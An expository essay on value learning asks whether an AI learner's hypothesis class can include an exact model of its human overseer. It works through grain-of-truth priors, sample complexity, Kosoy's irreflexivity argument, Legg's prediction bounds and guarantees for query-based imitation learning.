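# Can an AI's hypotheses include an exact model of its human overseer?

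## What it means for a learner to have the true human among its hypotheses

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research in which an AI system works out what people want from their judgments, instructions and actions, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote down in advance. The system is called the learner, and the person it learns from is the overseer. The learner starts with a set of candidate models of the overseer and shifts its confidence among them as evidence comes in. The strongest mathematical guarantees about the outcome of this process assume that one of the candidates is exactly right. It is far from clear that this assumption could ever hold when the overseer is a human being.

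Suppose an assistant writes two drafts of every letter and predicts which one its overseer, an editor, will approve. Her choice depends on the drafts, and probably also on what she read yesterday and how the last letter was received. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. The editor has a policy in this sense, even if nobody could write it down. An exact model of her would give her true probabilities after every possible history, including those that never occur.

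Suppose the assistant considers three candidate descriptions of how its overseer chooses between two drafts of a letter: she approves the shorter draft 90% of the time, she approves the more formal draft 80% of the time, or she picks at random. These candidates are its hypothesis class. Its prior is the weight it gives each candidate before seeing any data, say one third. Now she approves a draft that is both shorter and less formal than the other. The candidates assigned that choice probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, so Bayes' rule changes the weights to about 0.56 for "shorter", 0.13 for "more formal" and 0.31 for "random". The assistant updates these weights again when she chooses a draft of the next letter.

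If one of the candidates is the editor's actual policy, the learning problem is realizable, meaning that the hypothesis class contains the true source of the data. If the prior also gives the true candidate a non-zero weight, however small, the prior has a grain of truth. The weight must be non-zero from the start because Bayes' rule only multiplies existing weights, so a hypothesis that begins at zero stays at zero. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that this is bad if the hypothesis is true. The assistant has no candidate for an editor who likes short drafts in the morning and formal ones after lunch, so if that is the editor's actual policy, the assistant will not learn it from any number of letters.

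The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who meet repeatedly and learn each other's strategies. They showed that if each player gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses, both eventually predict the play accurately.

### What the guarantee buys

The central result is the merging-of-opinions theorem, which Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with a full proof, gives the condition as absolute continuity, which means that the learner may not assign probability zero to any event whose true probability is positive. Under that condition, the learner's forecasts of the whole future converge on the true ones with probability one. A learner satisfies the condition if it has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true hypothesis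 a positive prior weight w. Its probability for any event is then at least w times the true probability, and so is positive whenever the true probability is. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for merging.

If the editor follows a fixed rule with no randomness, and the assistant's prior gives that rule a weight of one in a million, the assistant will make at most 19 mistakes in predicting her choices. Each time it predicts the wrong draft, it must have given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability it has assigned to her whole record of choices falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below one in a million, the prior weight of her rule, and twenty halvings would take it below that. This argument, which is Leike's, holds whether or not the letters resemble each other, and in whatever order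 they arrive.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses leave out the truth, limits the merging guarantee to the path the agent actually follows. An assistant that only ever sends the editor polite letters will come to predict what she does with them, but it may stay wrong indefinitely about what she would do with a rude one. So even a learner with the true human among its hypotheses may not end up with an exact model of her. The guarantee is only that its errors will eventually be confined to situations it never visits.

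### A coin that the predictor never learns

The same introduction gives an example of the harm a missing hypothesis can do. A predictor watches a sequence of coin flips and assumes that they are independent tosses of one coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Its forecasts then follow Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after h heads in n flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

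If the flips come from a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the forecast converges to 0.65, the true bias. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the forecast converges to 1/2. The pattern is easy to spot and would allow better predictions, but 1/2 is the best that any fixed bias could do. The class doesn't contain the true process in this case, but a bias of 1/2 is an adequate substitute for somebody who only wants to know the share of heads.

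Now suppose the sequence runs 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads, 32 tails and so on. At the ends of these six runs the forecast for heads is 0.67, 0.40, 0.67, 0.35, 0.67 and 0.34, and it keeps swinging between about two thirds and one third forever. Each time the forecast for heads peaks, a run of tails begins that is longer than all the earlier runs combined. The forecast favors the wrong face for the first 5 flips of the run of 16, the first 11 of the run of 32 and the first 21 of the run of 64, so the stretches of error get longer as data accumulates.

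The predictor fails on this sequence only because its hypothesis class does not include the doubling rule. If the predictor also gave that rule a prior weight of one in a thousand, it would make at most nine mistakes on the sequence, by the halving argument above.

Strictly speaking, even the prior in the well-behaved coin example lacks a grain of truth. Laplace's prior spreads its weight over a continuum of biases, so no single bias, including the true 0.65, has positive probability. QuantEcon shows that the forecast of the next flip converges to the truth, but the forecast of the entire infinite future stays at the maximum distance of 1 from the truth after any number of flips. This is because the event "the share of heads tends to exactly 0.65" has a true probability of one, but the predictor gives it probability zero. This hardly matters for an assistant that only has to predict the next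 letter, but it is a reason to use the word "exact" carefully, since a learner can become almost perfectly accurate about each next choice without ever giving the exact model any weight.

A learner keeps some guarantees about predictive accuracy even when none of its hypotheses is true. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats the hypotheses as experts whom the learner trusts to different degrees. The learner's total loss exceeds that of any expert with prior weight w by at most log(1/w), where the loss on each observation is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to it. Other things can still go wrong. The weights can oscillate forever, the probabilities can be miscalibrated, and estimates of hidden variables behind the data can be bad. The last problem is a concern for value learning, because the assistant sees only what the editor approves, and what she wants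 is a hidden variable.

### Why the class has to leave something out

The obvious remedy is a bigger class. The price of size depends on sample complexity, the number of observations a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. The simplest case is a finite class H that contains the editor's true rule, with no randomness in her choices and with letters that arrive independently from one fixed source. Let ε be the error rate the assistant can live with and δ the risk it accepts of an unlucky sample. Then it is enough to see

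m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

letters and pick any hypothesis that fits them all. The reasoning takes two steps. A bad hypothesis, one that errs on more than a share ε of letters, fits m independent letters by luck with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm), and setting this no higher than δ gives the bound. With a million hypotheses, an error rate of 5% and a risk of 1%, the assistant needs 369 letters. Doubling the class adds only about 14 more.

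A learner can give the true human some prior weight and still learn nothing about her unseen choices if it includes every possible hypothesis and weights them all equally. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) considers a statistician who starts from such a uniform prior over every possible function to try to avoid all bias. Suppose an assistant does the same to predict which draft an editor will choose from each of 20 pairs. There are 2^20, or about a million, ways to choose one draft from each pair, and one of them is certainly the editor's. After the assistant has seen her choices on 10 pairs, 1,024 ways remain, and exactly half of them favor the first draft in pair 11. The same is true of every other pair it has not seen, so it still gives each draft in those pairs even odds.

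The no-free-lunch theorem is the general form of this. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, proves a version for classes that contain every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers on some set of 2m cases. For any learning algorithm that sees m examples, there is a true rule in the class on which the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of ending with an error rate above 1/8. Suppose the true answers are chosen by coin flips. The algorithm has seen at most half of the cases and can only guess on the rest, so it errs on at least a quarter of all cases on average. Some set of answers must be at least as bad as that average. If the class contains every pattern on arbitrarily large sets of cases, no finite sample size is enough for all the rules in it. The true rule is in the class throughout, so having the true human among its hypotheses is of little use to a learner if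 the class is too rich to learn.

Giving hypotheses unequal weights helps, up to a point. The Solomonoff prior covers every computable hypothesis and gives each a weight that shrinks with the length of its program. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) follows this approach and argues that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data are simple. But no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, and no usable substitute covers as much, because every predictor fails on some sequence. One can build such a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. Leike uses this construction to show that no predictor learns everything. If the predictor is a program, another program can produce the sequence it fails to predict.

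These theorems establish that the designer has to leave some hypotheses out, and has to choose which ones using knowledge that does not come from the data. They do not show that a human overseer falls outside every learnable class. They concern the worst case, and Sutherland objects that the world is not uniformly random, so some classes do work better than others in practice.

Learning theorists can also do without realizability by setting a weaker goal. Instead of aiming for an error close to zero, as in realizable learning, an agnostic learner aims for an error close to that of the best hypothesis in the class. If the best of the million candidates mispredicts the editor on 20% of letters, an agnostic learner with a tolerance of 5% should mispredict on at most 25%. This takes more data, because the learner has to tell good hypotheses from slightly better ones when none of them fits perfectly.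 Under the bound that Sutherland gives for finite classes, a million hypotheses with the same 5% tolerance and 1% chance of failure now require about 14,700 letters instead of 369. For yes-or-no predictions, the same classes are learnable with or without realizability, but without it there is no assurance that the best hypothesis is good. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that a small enough class comes with a guarantee relative to its best member, but that for every class there are situations in which even the best member is poor. Another approach keeps the Bayesian framework but uses credal sets as hypotheses. Each credal set is a convex set of probability distributions that leaves open which distribution is right.

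### Two meanings of "complex"

Arguments about whether a learner's hypotheses can include an exact model of a person tend to rely on the idea that people are complex. "Complex" can refer to two different quantities, and one can be large when the other is small. One is description length (Kolmogorov complexity), the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something. The other is the amount of computation needed to evaluate or simulate it.

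If a table gives a yes or no for each of a billion numbered drafts and the entries follow no pattern, its description length is huge, because no program much shorter than a billion bits can reproduce it. But using the table takes very little computation, since each answer takes one lookup.

Conversely, a function can be easy to specify but hard to compute. One example is the function that takes a network and returns the size of its largest clique, the largest group in which every member is linked to every other. A few lines of code can specify it by checking every group and keeping the largest that qualifies. But a network of 100 nodes has about 10^30 groups, and nobody knows a method that is fast on all networks. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar case on a larger scale, in which an agent knows the true physics and starting state of its universe but can work out the consequences only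 very roughly.

A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* described a class of two hypotheses about networks. One returns the size of the largest clique, a group of nodes that all link to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no links inside it. Both are infeasible to run on large networks, but a learner that can ask for the function's value on a network of its choice can tell them apart with one question. It asks about a network of n nodes that all link to each other, where the clique function returns n and the other returns 1. So a class can be easy to learn even when its hypotheses are infeasible to run. Someone replying in the same thread accepted this but called such cases contrived, which seems fair. Even after identifying the function with certainty, the learner still cannot predict its value on the next large and tangled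 network.

Description length determines how much data a learner needs. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, so ln|H| in the sample bound grows in proportion to L, and the learner has to be told each arbitrary entry in the billion-entry table. The computation needed to run a hypothesis determines whether the learner can get predictions from it. Some priors penalize both description length and computation. The speed prior that Leike describes, for example, takes the weight a program earns by being short and divides it by the program's running time. Irreflexivity, the principle that an agent cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent itself, concerns only computation, so it could rule out an exact model of a person even if that model had a short description.

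## The case that no learnable class contains the overseer

The argument from irreflexivity comes mostly from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents for AI alignment, and from people who have worked with her or explained her ideas. They usually make it about the whole world. Turned on a human overseer and made as strong as possible, it goes like this:

1. A learner has to work with each of its hypotheses, so each hypothesis costs less to run than the learner.
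2. A human being is a general reasoner, and computing her exact policy costs at least about as much as running the learner.
3. Therefore her exact policy is not among the learner's hypotheses.
4. A designer who widens the class to let her in must also let in all the other people she might have been, and a class that wide is too costly to learn.
5. Therefore no class that the learner can feasibly learn contains her.

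No single source contains all five steps. Kosoy and her co-workers argue for step 1 in general, and they reach conclusions like steps 3 and 5 about the world an AI operates in. Step 2 extends their argument, and the case about people depends on it.

### Why a hypothesis must cost less than the learner

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI alignment research podcast, Kosoy explained why an agent's hypotheses cannot include a perfect model of the agent itself. The agent has to work with every hypothesis in its space, so each one must take less computation than the agent does.

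Suppose the letter-writing assistant can do a trillion operations before it has to predict which draft the editor will approve. If it runs a million candidate models of the editor with equal shares, each gets a million operations. A candidate that needs a trillion operations would leave none for the others, and one that needs two trillion could not finish in time even if it ran alone.

This limit applies to running a hypothesis, not to writing it down. A program can contain its own complete source code through a standard trick called quining. Demski and Garrabrant use quining to let an agent's program and its universe's program refer to each other. So an agent could hold a full description of itself, but it could not run that description to the end and also do its other work in the same time.

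Demski and Garrabrant also make an argument about size, contrasting Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible version of the game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the environment she is trying to understand. Emmy has to be smaller than her environment, and a fully detailed model of it would have to include every detail of Emmy. They object that the guarantees for AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, depend on its being much bigger than the world it learns about.

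In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Alex Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy argue that if the environment takes more computation than the learning algorithm, no hypothesis that the algorithm can easily compute will describe the environment perfectly. They think this must be true of an AI with general intelligence, because its environment is the entire world, which contains the AI and can also contain agents more complex than it. Brittany Gelb's exposition, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls this limit irreflexivity and draws the same conclusion about the world.

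Kosoy told AXRP that Bayesian agents therefore have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. All of an agent's hypotheses are easy to compute, so it assigns probability one to the world being easy to compute. Averaging over hypotheses does not help, because the agent can compute the average too. In the example, every candidate editor takes at most a million operations. If computing the real editor's choices exactly takes more, the assistant starts out certain of something false, and no number of letters will correct it, since Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight of zero.

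But the equal shares in this example make step 1 look stronger than it is, because a learner does not have to run all of its hypotheses. A statistician who fits a straight line to data doesn't try every possible line, because a formula gives the best one directly. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* announced a proof about AI systems that learn to imitate people. In the comments, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested that efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Kosoy agreed that such algorithms probably don't run every hypothesis, though she thought they could consider several plausible ones.

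If the assistant runs only its current favorite hypothesis, that hypothesis can use nearly all of the trillion operations. Step 1 then shows only that no hypothesis the learner runs can use more computation than the learner itself. This still excludes an exact model of the editor if the model needs more computation than the entire assistant, but needing more than a millionth of the assistant's computation is no longer enough to exclude it.

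### From the world to the person

The usual reason for placing the truth outside the class does not apply to a person. Steven Byrnes, who summarized Kosoy's research from the outside in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, points out that some of the atoms in the universe make up the computer that runs the AI, so a complete model of the universe would have to include the AI. The editor does not contain the assistant in this way. She may have some idea of how it works, but she doesn't carry out its computations in her head.

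This reason can be disputed even for the world. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* suggests a model of everything outside the computer, on the condition that the computer keeps working. As long as that condition holds, such a model can be considered as true as a model of everything, and it does not have to include the agent.

Arguments about modeling other agents apply more directly to the overseer, but they show only that two agents cannot both have perfect models of each other. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an agent called Omega has a perfect model of a man called Bob. Bob then cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because it would include a perfect model of Bob. This does not prevent Omega from modeling Bob. In value learning, the AI tries to model the human, and hardly any overseer could simulate the AI in return. Kosoy says in the AXRP interview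 that brains obey the laws of physics, so a big enough computer could in theory predict everything a person would do.

It is hard to find anyone who says that irreflexivity excludes the human in particular. The imitation proof is a natural place to look, because it is about a learner that models a person. The imitator learns by watching a human demonstrator, and asks the human to act whenever its plausible models disagree about what the human would do. The proof assumes a positive prior weight on the demonstrator's true policy, and the stated justification is that the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator.

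Kosoy commented that one should question the assumption of realizability, but her specific worry was about "amplifying" a person. Some researchers hope to do this by having many imitations of that person work together, training a new imitator on the group, and repeating the process. Kosoy wrote that after enough rounds the system would be too complex for exact simulation, "even if it wasn't to begin with". This leaves open whether one unamplified human is too complex.

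In the same discussion she described her own proofs about delegation, in which an AI sometimes hands control to a human advisor and learns from the advisor which actions are safe. These proofs assume that one of the AI's hypotheses exactly describes the advisor's behavior, so it would be odd to read her as saying that irreflexivity alone rules this out. Her use of the assumption is not evidence that it holds, because people often assume things they doubt in order to prove a theorem.

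Christiano raised a different problem with the imitation proof. He guessed that the true demonstrator's prior weight is below 2^(−10^14). This is a claim about description length, so the class can still contain the true human, but a weight that small makes the guarantees nearly useless. If the overseer's choices involve no randomness, the halving argument would allow the learner up to a hundred trillion mistakes.

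*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) says that modeling people exactly is unrealistic. The paper models human evaluators' beliefs in order to interpret their feedback, since they may have false beliefs about what an AI did. It relaxes the requirement of exactness because nobody has an explicit specification even of the features a person uses to think about the AI's behavior. That limits what a designer can write down, but a learner might still find a model that its designer could not have written. This reason therefore does not show that every learnable class leaves the human out.

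Step 2 therefore needs its own support. One argument for it starts from the definition of a policy, which covers every possible history. In some of those histories, the editor gets a letter asking her to check a proof or to work through a computer program with pencil and paper. No general shortcut is known for predicting what an arbitrary program will do, so an exact model of the editor has to be able to do any work she could do.

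This does not make her hard to compute. If she carried out one step per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, for 40 years, she would complete 288 million steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in under a second. If people are hard to compute, it must be because ordinary judgments, such as finding a letter too cold, require an enormous amount of processing in the brain.

It is also unclear how much of that processing an exact model would have to repeat. A program that counts to a trillion and then prints "yes" takes a while to run, but another program can predict its output perfectly by printing "yes" at once. The relevant amount of computation is what the most efficient program would need to give exactly the editor's probabilities, and nobody knows how much that is.

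The best support for step 2 is probably that the assistant does not see everything that influences the editor. Her choice may depend on a conversation with a colleague, the morning's news or the advice of another AI system. If the assistant sees only the letters and her decisions, the true probability of her next decision depends on how likely these other influences are. An exact model of the editor then has to include the parts of the world that influence her, so the arguments about the world apply again. A complete record of what she sees and hears would remove this difficulty, at least in principle.

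### Why the designer cannot simply widen the class

Suppose the designer gives the assistant enough computation to run a model of a person. The designer does not know in advance who the editor will be, so the class has to include a model of every person the editor might be. If people differed in only 100 yes-or-no respects, the class would need 2^100 models, or about 10^30, and each would take as much computation to run as a model of the editor. This is the idea behind step 4.

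Kosoy's review of her research program, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes the classes that a learner can handle in a reasonable time. The simplest are small Markov decision processes, in which the world is always in one state from a fixed list, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Learning takes longer as the list grows. This is manageable for a board with a few squares, but 100 objects with ten possible states each have 10^100 combinations. Some feasible classes go somewhat further, for example by describing states through a limited number of features. Kosoy judges that none of them is rich enough for sophisticated models of the real world.

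She then gives the most careful version of the argument. To do nearly as well as its prior allows, a learner must typically be able to find a nearly optimal way of acting under each hypothesis. This "usually implies" that the hypotheses are feasible to simulate, and if so, one can no longer assume that the truth is among them.

The argument holds only "typically" and "usually", so it is not a proof. A hypothesis could be hard to simulate but easy to act on. For example, if the editor always wants to see both drafts, the assistant can serve her perfectly by sending both, however hard it is to compute which one she will choose. Such exceptions are of little help to a learner that has to predict her choices.

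Kosoy treats the lack of a rich and feasible class as an open problem. She would like to find a prior that favors simple hypotheses, is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the world, and still allows efficient learning. She finds it plausible that deep learning already works with such a prior, and gives transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, as an example. A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* cites a result by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who studied the training of three-layer networks. According to the comment, the class that such training can learn contains everything that a similar network with sufficiently smooth activations can express. (Activations are the functions that the network's units apply to their inputs.)

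So the figure of 10^30 possible people is not decisive by itself. A network with only 100 weights, each limited to two values, has that many settings, and people routinely train networks with vastly more. Training adjusts all the weights together instead of trying the settings one by one. Step 4 is convincing for a learner that has to examine its hypotheses individually, but for other learners it is a reasonable guess based on the methods people understand so far. Still, the success of deep learning does not show that any network the assistant could train would match the editor's probabilities exactly, because a class can be very useful without containing an exact model of her.

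### Costly to run but easy to learn

A more basic objection is that a hypothesis can take too much computation to run and still be easy to learn. One example is a pair of functions on networks that a learner can tell apart with a single question. Both are NP-hard, so a fast method for either would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The reader who proposed the example in the comments on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* suspected that the difficulty of learning depends on how complex the whole class is, not on how much computation its individual members take to run.

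The example works even if the learner doesn't choose its question. Suppose the learner sees the function's value for a network with 100 nodes and only ten links. The largest clique has at most five nodes, because six nodes that all link to each other need 15 links. The largest group with no links inside it has at least 90 nodes, because removing one end of each link removes at most ten nodes. So if the value is 90 or more, the learner knows which function it is. Similarly, an editor's easy decisions might reveal the rule behind her hard ones.

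Conversely, an agent may be unable to feasibly work out what to do even when each of its hypotheses takes little computation to run. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that when some actions are irreversible, even approximating the best course of action is NP-hard for a small number of hypotheses, each a deterministic process with few states. The computation needed to run the hypotheses is therefore a poor guide, in both directions, to the computation needed to learn.

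Part of the disagreement is about what "learning" means. Kosoy says in the agenda that an agent has learned a fact when its behavior is optimal given that fact. By this standard, a learner that has identified the clique function but can't compute it on large networks has not learned to predict it. By the reader's standard, there was nothing to learn beyond which of the two functions is the right one. An assistant that has to predict the editor's decisions needs Kosoy's kind of learning, but the reader's kind might be enough for one that can leave the hard letters to her.

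Kosoy called such cases contrived. She found it extremely implausible that anyone could find a class that (i) can be specified in practice, (ii) is feasible to learn, and (iii) contains an exact description of the real universe. Her first condition requires that the designer can build the learner without already knowing everything about the universe and writing it in. People use learning algorithms because there is a lot they don't know and a lot more that would take too long to write down, so the class has to be extremely broad and mostly uninformative.

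If we replace the universe with the editor, it is easy to satisfy any two of these conditions:

- The three simple rules about short, formal and random choices are easy to specify and to learn, but the editor doesn't follow any of them exactly.
- A class whose only member is her exact policy contains her and takes no data to learn, but the designer would have to know the policy already.
- The class of all programs up to a generous length and running time takes one line to specify, and it contains her if any program within those limits computes her probabilities. But the obvious way to learn it is to search through the programs, and their number roughly doubles with every bit of added length.

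The clique example has the same weakness as the class with one member. It is easy to learn because whoever chose its two functions already knew that one of them was the true one.

The reader is right that needing too much computation to run does not make a hypothesis impossible to learn, and Kosoy is right that the example doesn't show a designer how to build a class around an unknown person. But her reply rests on a judgment about what is plausible for the universe, and the third condition is much easier to meet for one person. The reply still has some force because a designer has to start from a broad class, but showing that this class must exclude the overseer would take a separate argument.

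Kosoy also describes a possible way around the problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She considers "metacognitive" agents, which can run programs of their choice, observe the outputs, and form beliefs about what other programs would output. Such an agent can easily state the hypothesis that the world behaves according to a certain program, even if running that program would take far too much computation. As long as the world is computable, she writes, the agent can describe it exactly, apart from its uncertainty about computations. The same would be true of the hypothesis that the overseer behaves according to a certain program.

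The drawback is that the agent now has to learn facts about computations, and the full truth about those is uncomputable, so it too lies outside the agent's hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian agent can't tell how much credit a hypothesis deserves from the evidence if it doesn't know what the hypothesis predicts. An assistant with the editor's true program among its hypotheses could test it on letters where the program's output was easy to work out, much as the network with ten links is used to decide between the two functions. On the remaining letters, it would have the right hypothesis and still not know what she would choose.

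## The case that a learner larger than the human can contain one

The reply to this argument is that a person is finite, and an AI could have far more computing power than one brain. Kosoy grants that a big enough computer could predict a person. Her example is Omega, the perfect predictor from decision theory.

### Why Omega can model Bob but Bob cannot model Omega

In Newcomb's problem, as Kosoy explained on AXRP, Omega offers Bob a choice between taking only the first of two boxes and taking both. The second box holds $1,000. The first holds $1 million if Omega predicted that Bob would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted that he would take both. Omega is always right, because it simulates Bob before it fills the boxes.

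Suppose Bob needs 10^15 operations to make a decision, and Omega can do 10^20. Omega can simulate Bob's whole deliberation with a hundred-thousandth of its capacity and read off his choice. If Bob tries to simulate Omega in turn, the simulation never ends, because Omega's computation includes a run of Bob, which now includes a run of Omega, and so on. A shortcut to Omega's prediction wouldn't work either. If Bob could learn the prediction before choosing, he could do the opposite, and Omega would not be a perfect predictor.

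In value learning, the editor is in Bob's position. She may know useful things about her assistant, just as Bob may know that Omega is always right, which gives him enough reason to take one box. As long as she doesn't hear the assistant's prediction before she acts, the prediction creates no paradox.

### How large a predictor has to be

A theorem that Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) gives one measure of how large the learner has to be. Legg considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next symbol. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. It has unlimited data and unlimited computing time. Let K(p) be the description length of such a predictor p. If p can learn every sequence with a description length of at most n bits, then

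K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p.

The proof uses the fact that any predictor p fails on a sequence that always continues with the symbol p doesn't predict. A program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than p, since it just runs p and flips each prediction. But p can learn every sequence that has a description of n bits or fewer, so this program must be longer than n bits. Therefore p must be at least about n bits long.

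Legg also shows that a predictor barely longer than n bits is enough to learn any endless sequence generated by a program of at most n bits. The predictor stores the number of such programs that produce output forever. Before each guess, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until that number of them have each produced one more symbol than it has seen so far. It then picks one of those whose output matches the symbols seen so far and guesses that program's next symbol. Eventually, the programs that stop producing output fall short of the required length and the endless programs that generate a different sequence fail to match, so the predictor stops making mistakes.

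Christiano's guess about the prior weight of a true human corresponds to a description of about 10^14 bits, or 12.5 terabytes, which would fit on one hard drive. Legg's construction gives a predictor that can learn everything with a description up to that length, and the predictor's own description is longer by fewer than 100 bits plus a constant. The learner's description therefore has to be only slightly longer than the person's. However, this predictor runs about 2^(10^14) programs before each guess.

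The predictor needs its long built-in number only because no general method can tell which programs will stall. If each program gets a fixed time to produce its next symbol, a short predictor can discard the ones that overrun, but it needs more computing time instead of a longer description. Legg notes that the theorem also applies to computing time, because flipping a symbol takes almost none. A predictor that can learn every sequence that takes up to T steps per symbol must itself take about T steps per symbol. This agrees with irreflexivity, and a learner with more computing power than a person can meet the condition.

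The theorem is about learning every sequence up to some limit of complexity, and a single complex sequence can be much easier to learn. If a sequence starts with a million random symbols and continues with zeros forever, a program that always guesses zero will learn it. Legg also proves that some sequences can be learned only by predictors about as complex as the sequences are, and nobody knows which kind of sequence the editor resembles.

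### What containing the overseer would buy

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the full proof of what an imitation learner can achieve if its hypotheses include an exact model of the human. Unlike other proofs about imitation, it doesn't assume that the learner can reset its environment after each attempt. This matters for work such as a sales representative's emails to clients, because a relationship with a client can't be reset.

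The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of policies, which by assumption includes the demonstrator's own. The list can be enormous. It could include, for instance, every program that computes a policy in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs. At each step, the imitator then does three things:

1. It ranks the policies by their current weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it.
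2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives, and it takes the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead, and it learns from what she does.

Suppose the three kept policies put the editor's chance of approving the shorter of two drafts at 90%, 80% and 60%. The assistant then has a 60% chance of picking the shorter draft itself, a 10% chance of picking the longer one, and a 30% chance of asking her.

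If the true policy has a prior weight of w, it stays among the kept policies forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. For a prior weight of one in a million and an α of one in a billion, that is 99.9%. There is also a limit on asking. Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step. The expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

|A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of available actions. Because this is finite, the probability of asking has to shrink toward zero, although the questions may never stop entirely. With two drafts and the weights above, the limit is about 5 × 10^34, so the editor could get a question about every letter of her career without exceeding it.

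The imitator did far better in a toy example. A travel agent decides what kind of restaurant to recommend to each of three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. She answers yes to each question with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. This allows 3^12, or about half a million, possible agents. There were 32,768 time steps, and a client needed a recommendation in about 12,000 of them. The imitator queried the agent an average of about 487 times per run over 20 runs. No client quit, which a client does if it becomes clear that the recommendations don't follow his wishes.

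Cohen and colleagues' main result limits the probability of events that would be unlikely if the editor always acted, such as sending a letter that ruins the firm. When her true policy is among those the assistant keeps, the assistant never picks an action itself with a higher probability than she would. Including the times it asks her, its total chance of an action is at most 1 + θ times hers. These factors multiply over time. If the values of θ add up to no more than 10 over a whole run, the disaster is at most e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as it would be under the editor. That bound is tolerable if the disaster had a one-in-a-billion chance under her, but useless if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance, because the bound then exceeds 100%.

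The published bound has to allow for much more asking, so it is much weaker. With the weights above, it can rule out the event only if the editor's own chance of causing it is below about one in 10^(158 billion). The bound also requires that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it.

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave an example to show that a better proof could not remove the worst-case dependence on w. There are N hypotheses, one of them true, and N dangerous decisions. On each decision, exactly one hypothesis disagrees with the rest. Usually that hypothesis is wrong, but on one decision it is the true one, and following the others would cause a catastrophe. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. Cohen agreed about the worst case but called it preposterous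 as a description of the real world, where, he argued, at least half of the rival hypotheses would fail on something as ordinary as the wording of the next paragraph.

Kosoy sketched a scheme that needs fewer questions when the person's choices involve no randomness. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that the treacherous hypotheses have a combined prior weight of at most ε. The learner adds up the weight behind each answer and asks the human only if both answers have some support and neither leads by more than ε. The number of questions is then roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano accepted this for Bayesian learners, but he saw a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more.

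These results all assume that the learner contains the editor. Cohen and colleagues list this assumption among the main weaknesses of their work and expect that a computational model of a demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the real demonstrator.

### The cost of considering many people

The imitator has to consult every policy it keeps, and it can keep up to 1/α of them. The policy with the nth-largest weight has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n, so the imitator drops it once n exceeds 1/α. If α is one in a billion, the imitator might have to consult a billion candidate editors for every letter.

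*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) draws on consultations with more than 30 experts to estimate how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does. Carlsmith most trusts estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. A simple version multiplies the number of connections between neurons by how often signals cross them and by the operations needed for each signal. He finds figures between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second plausible. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 are needed.

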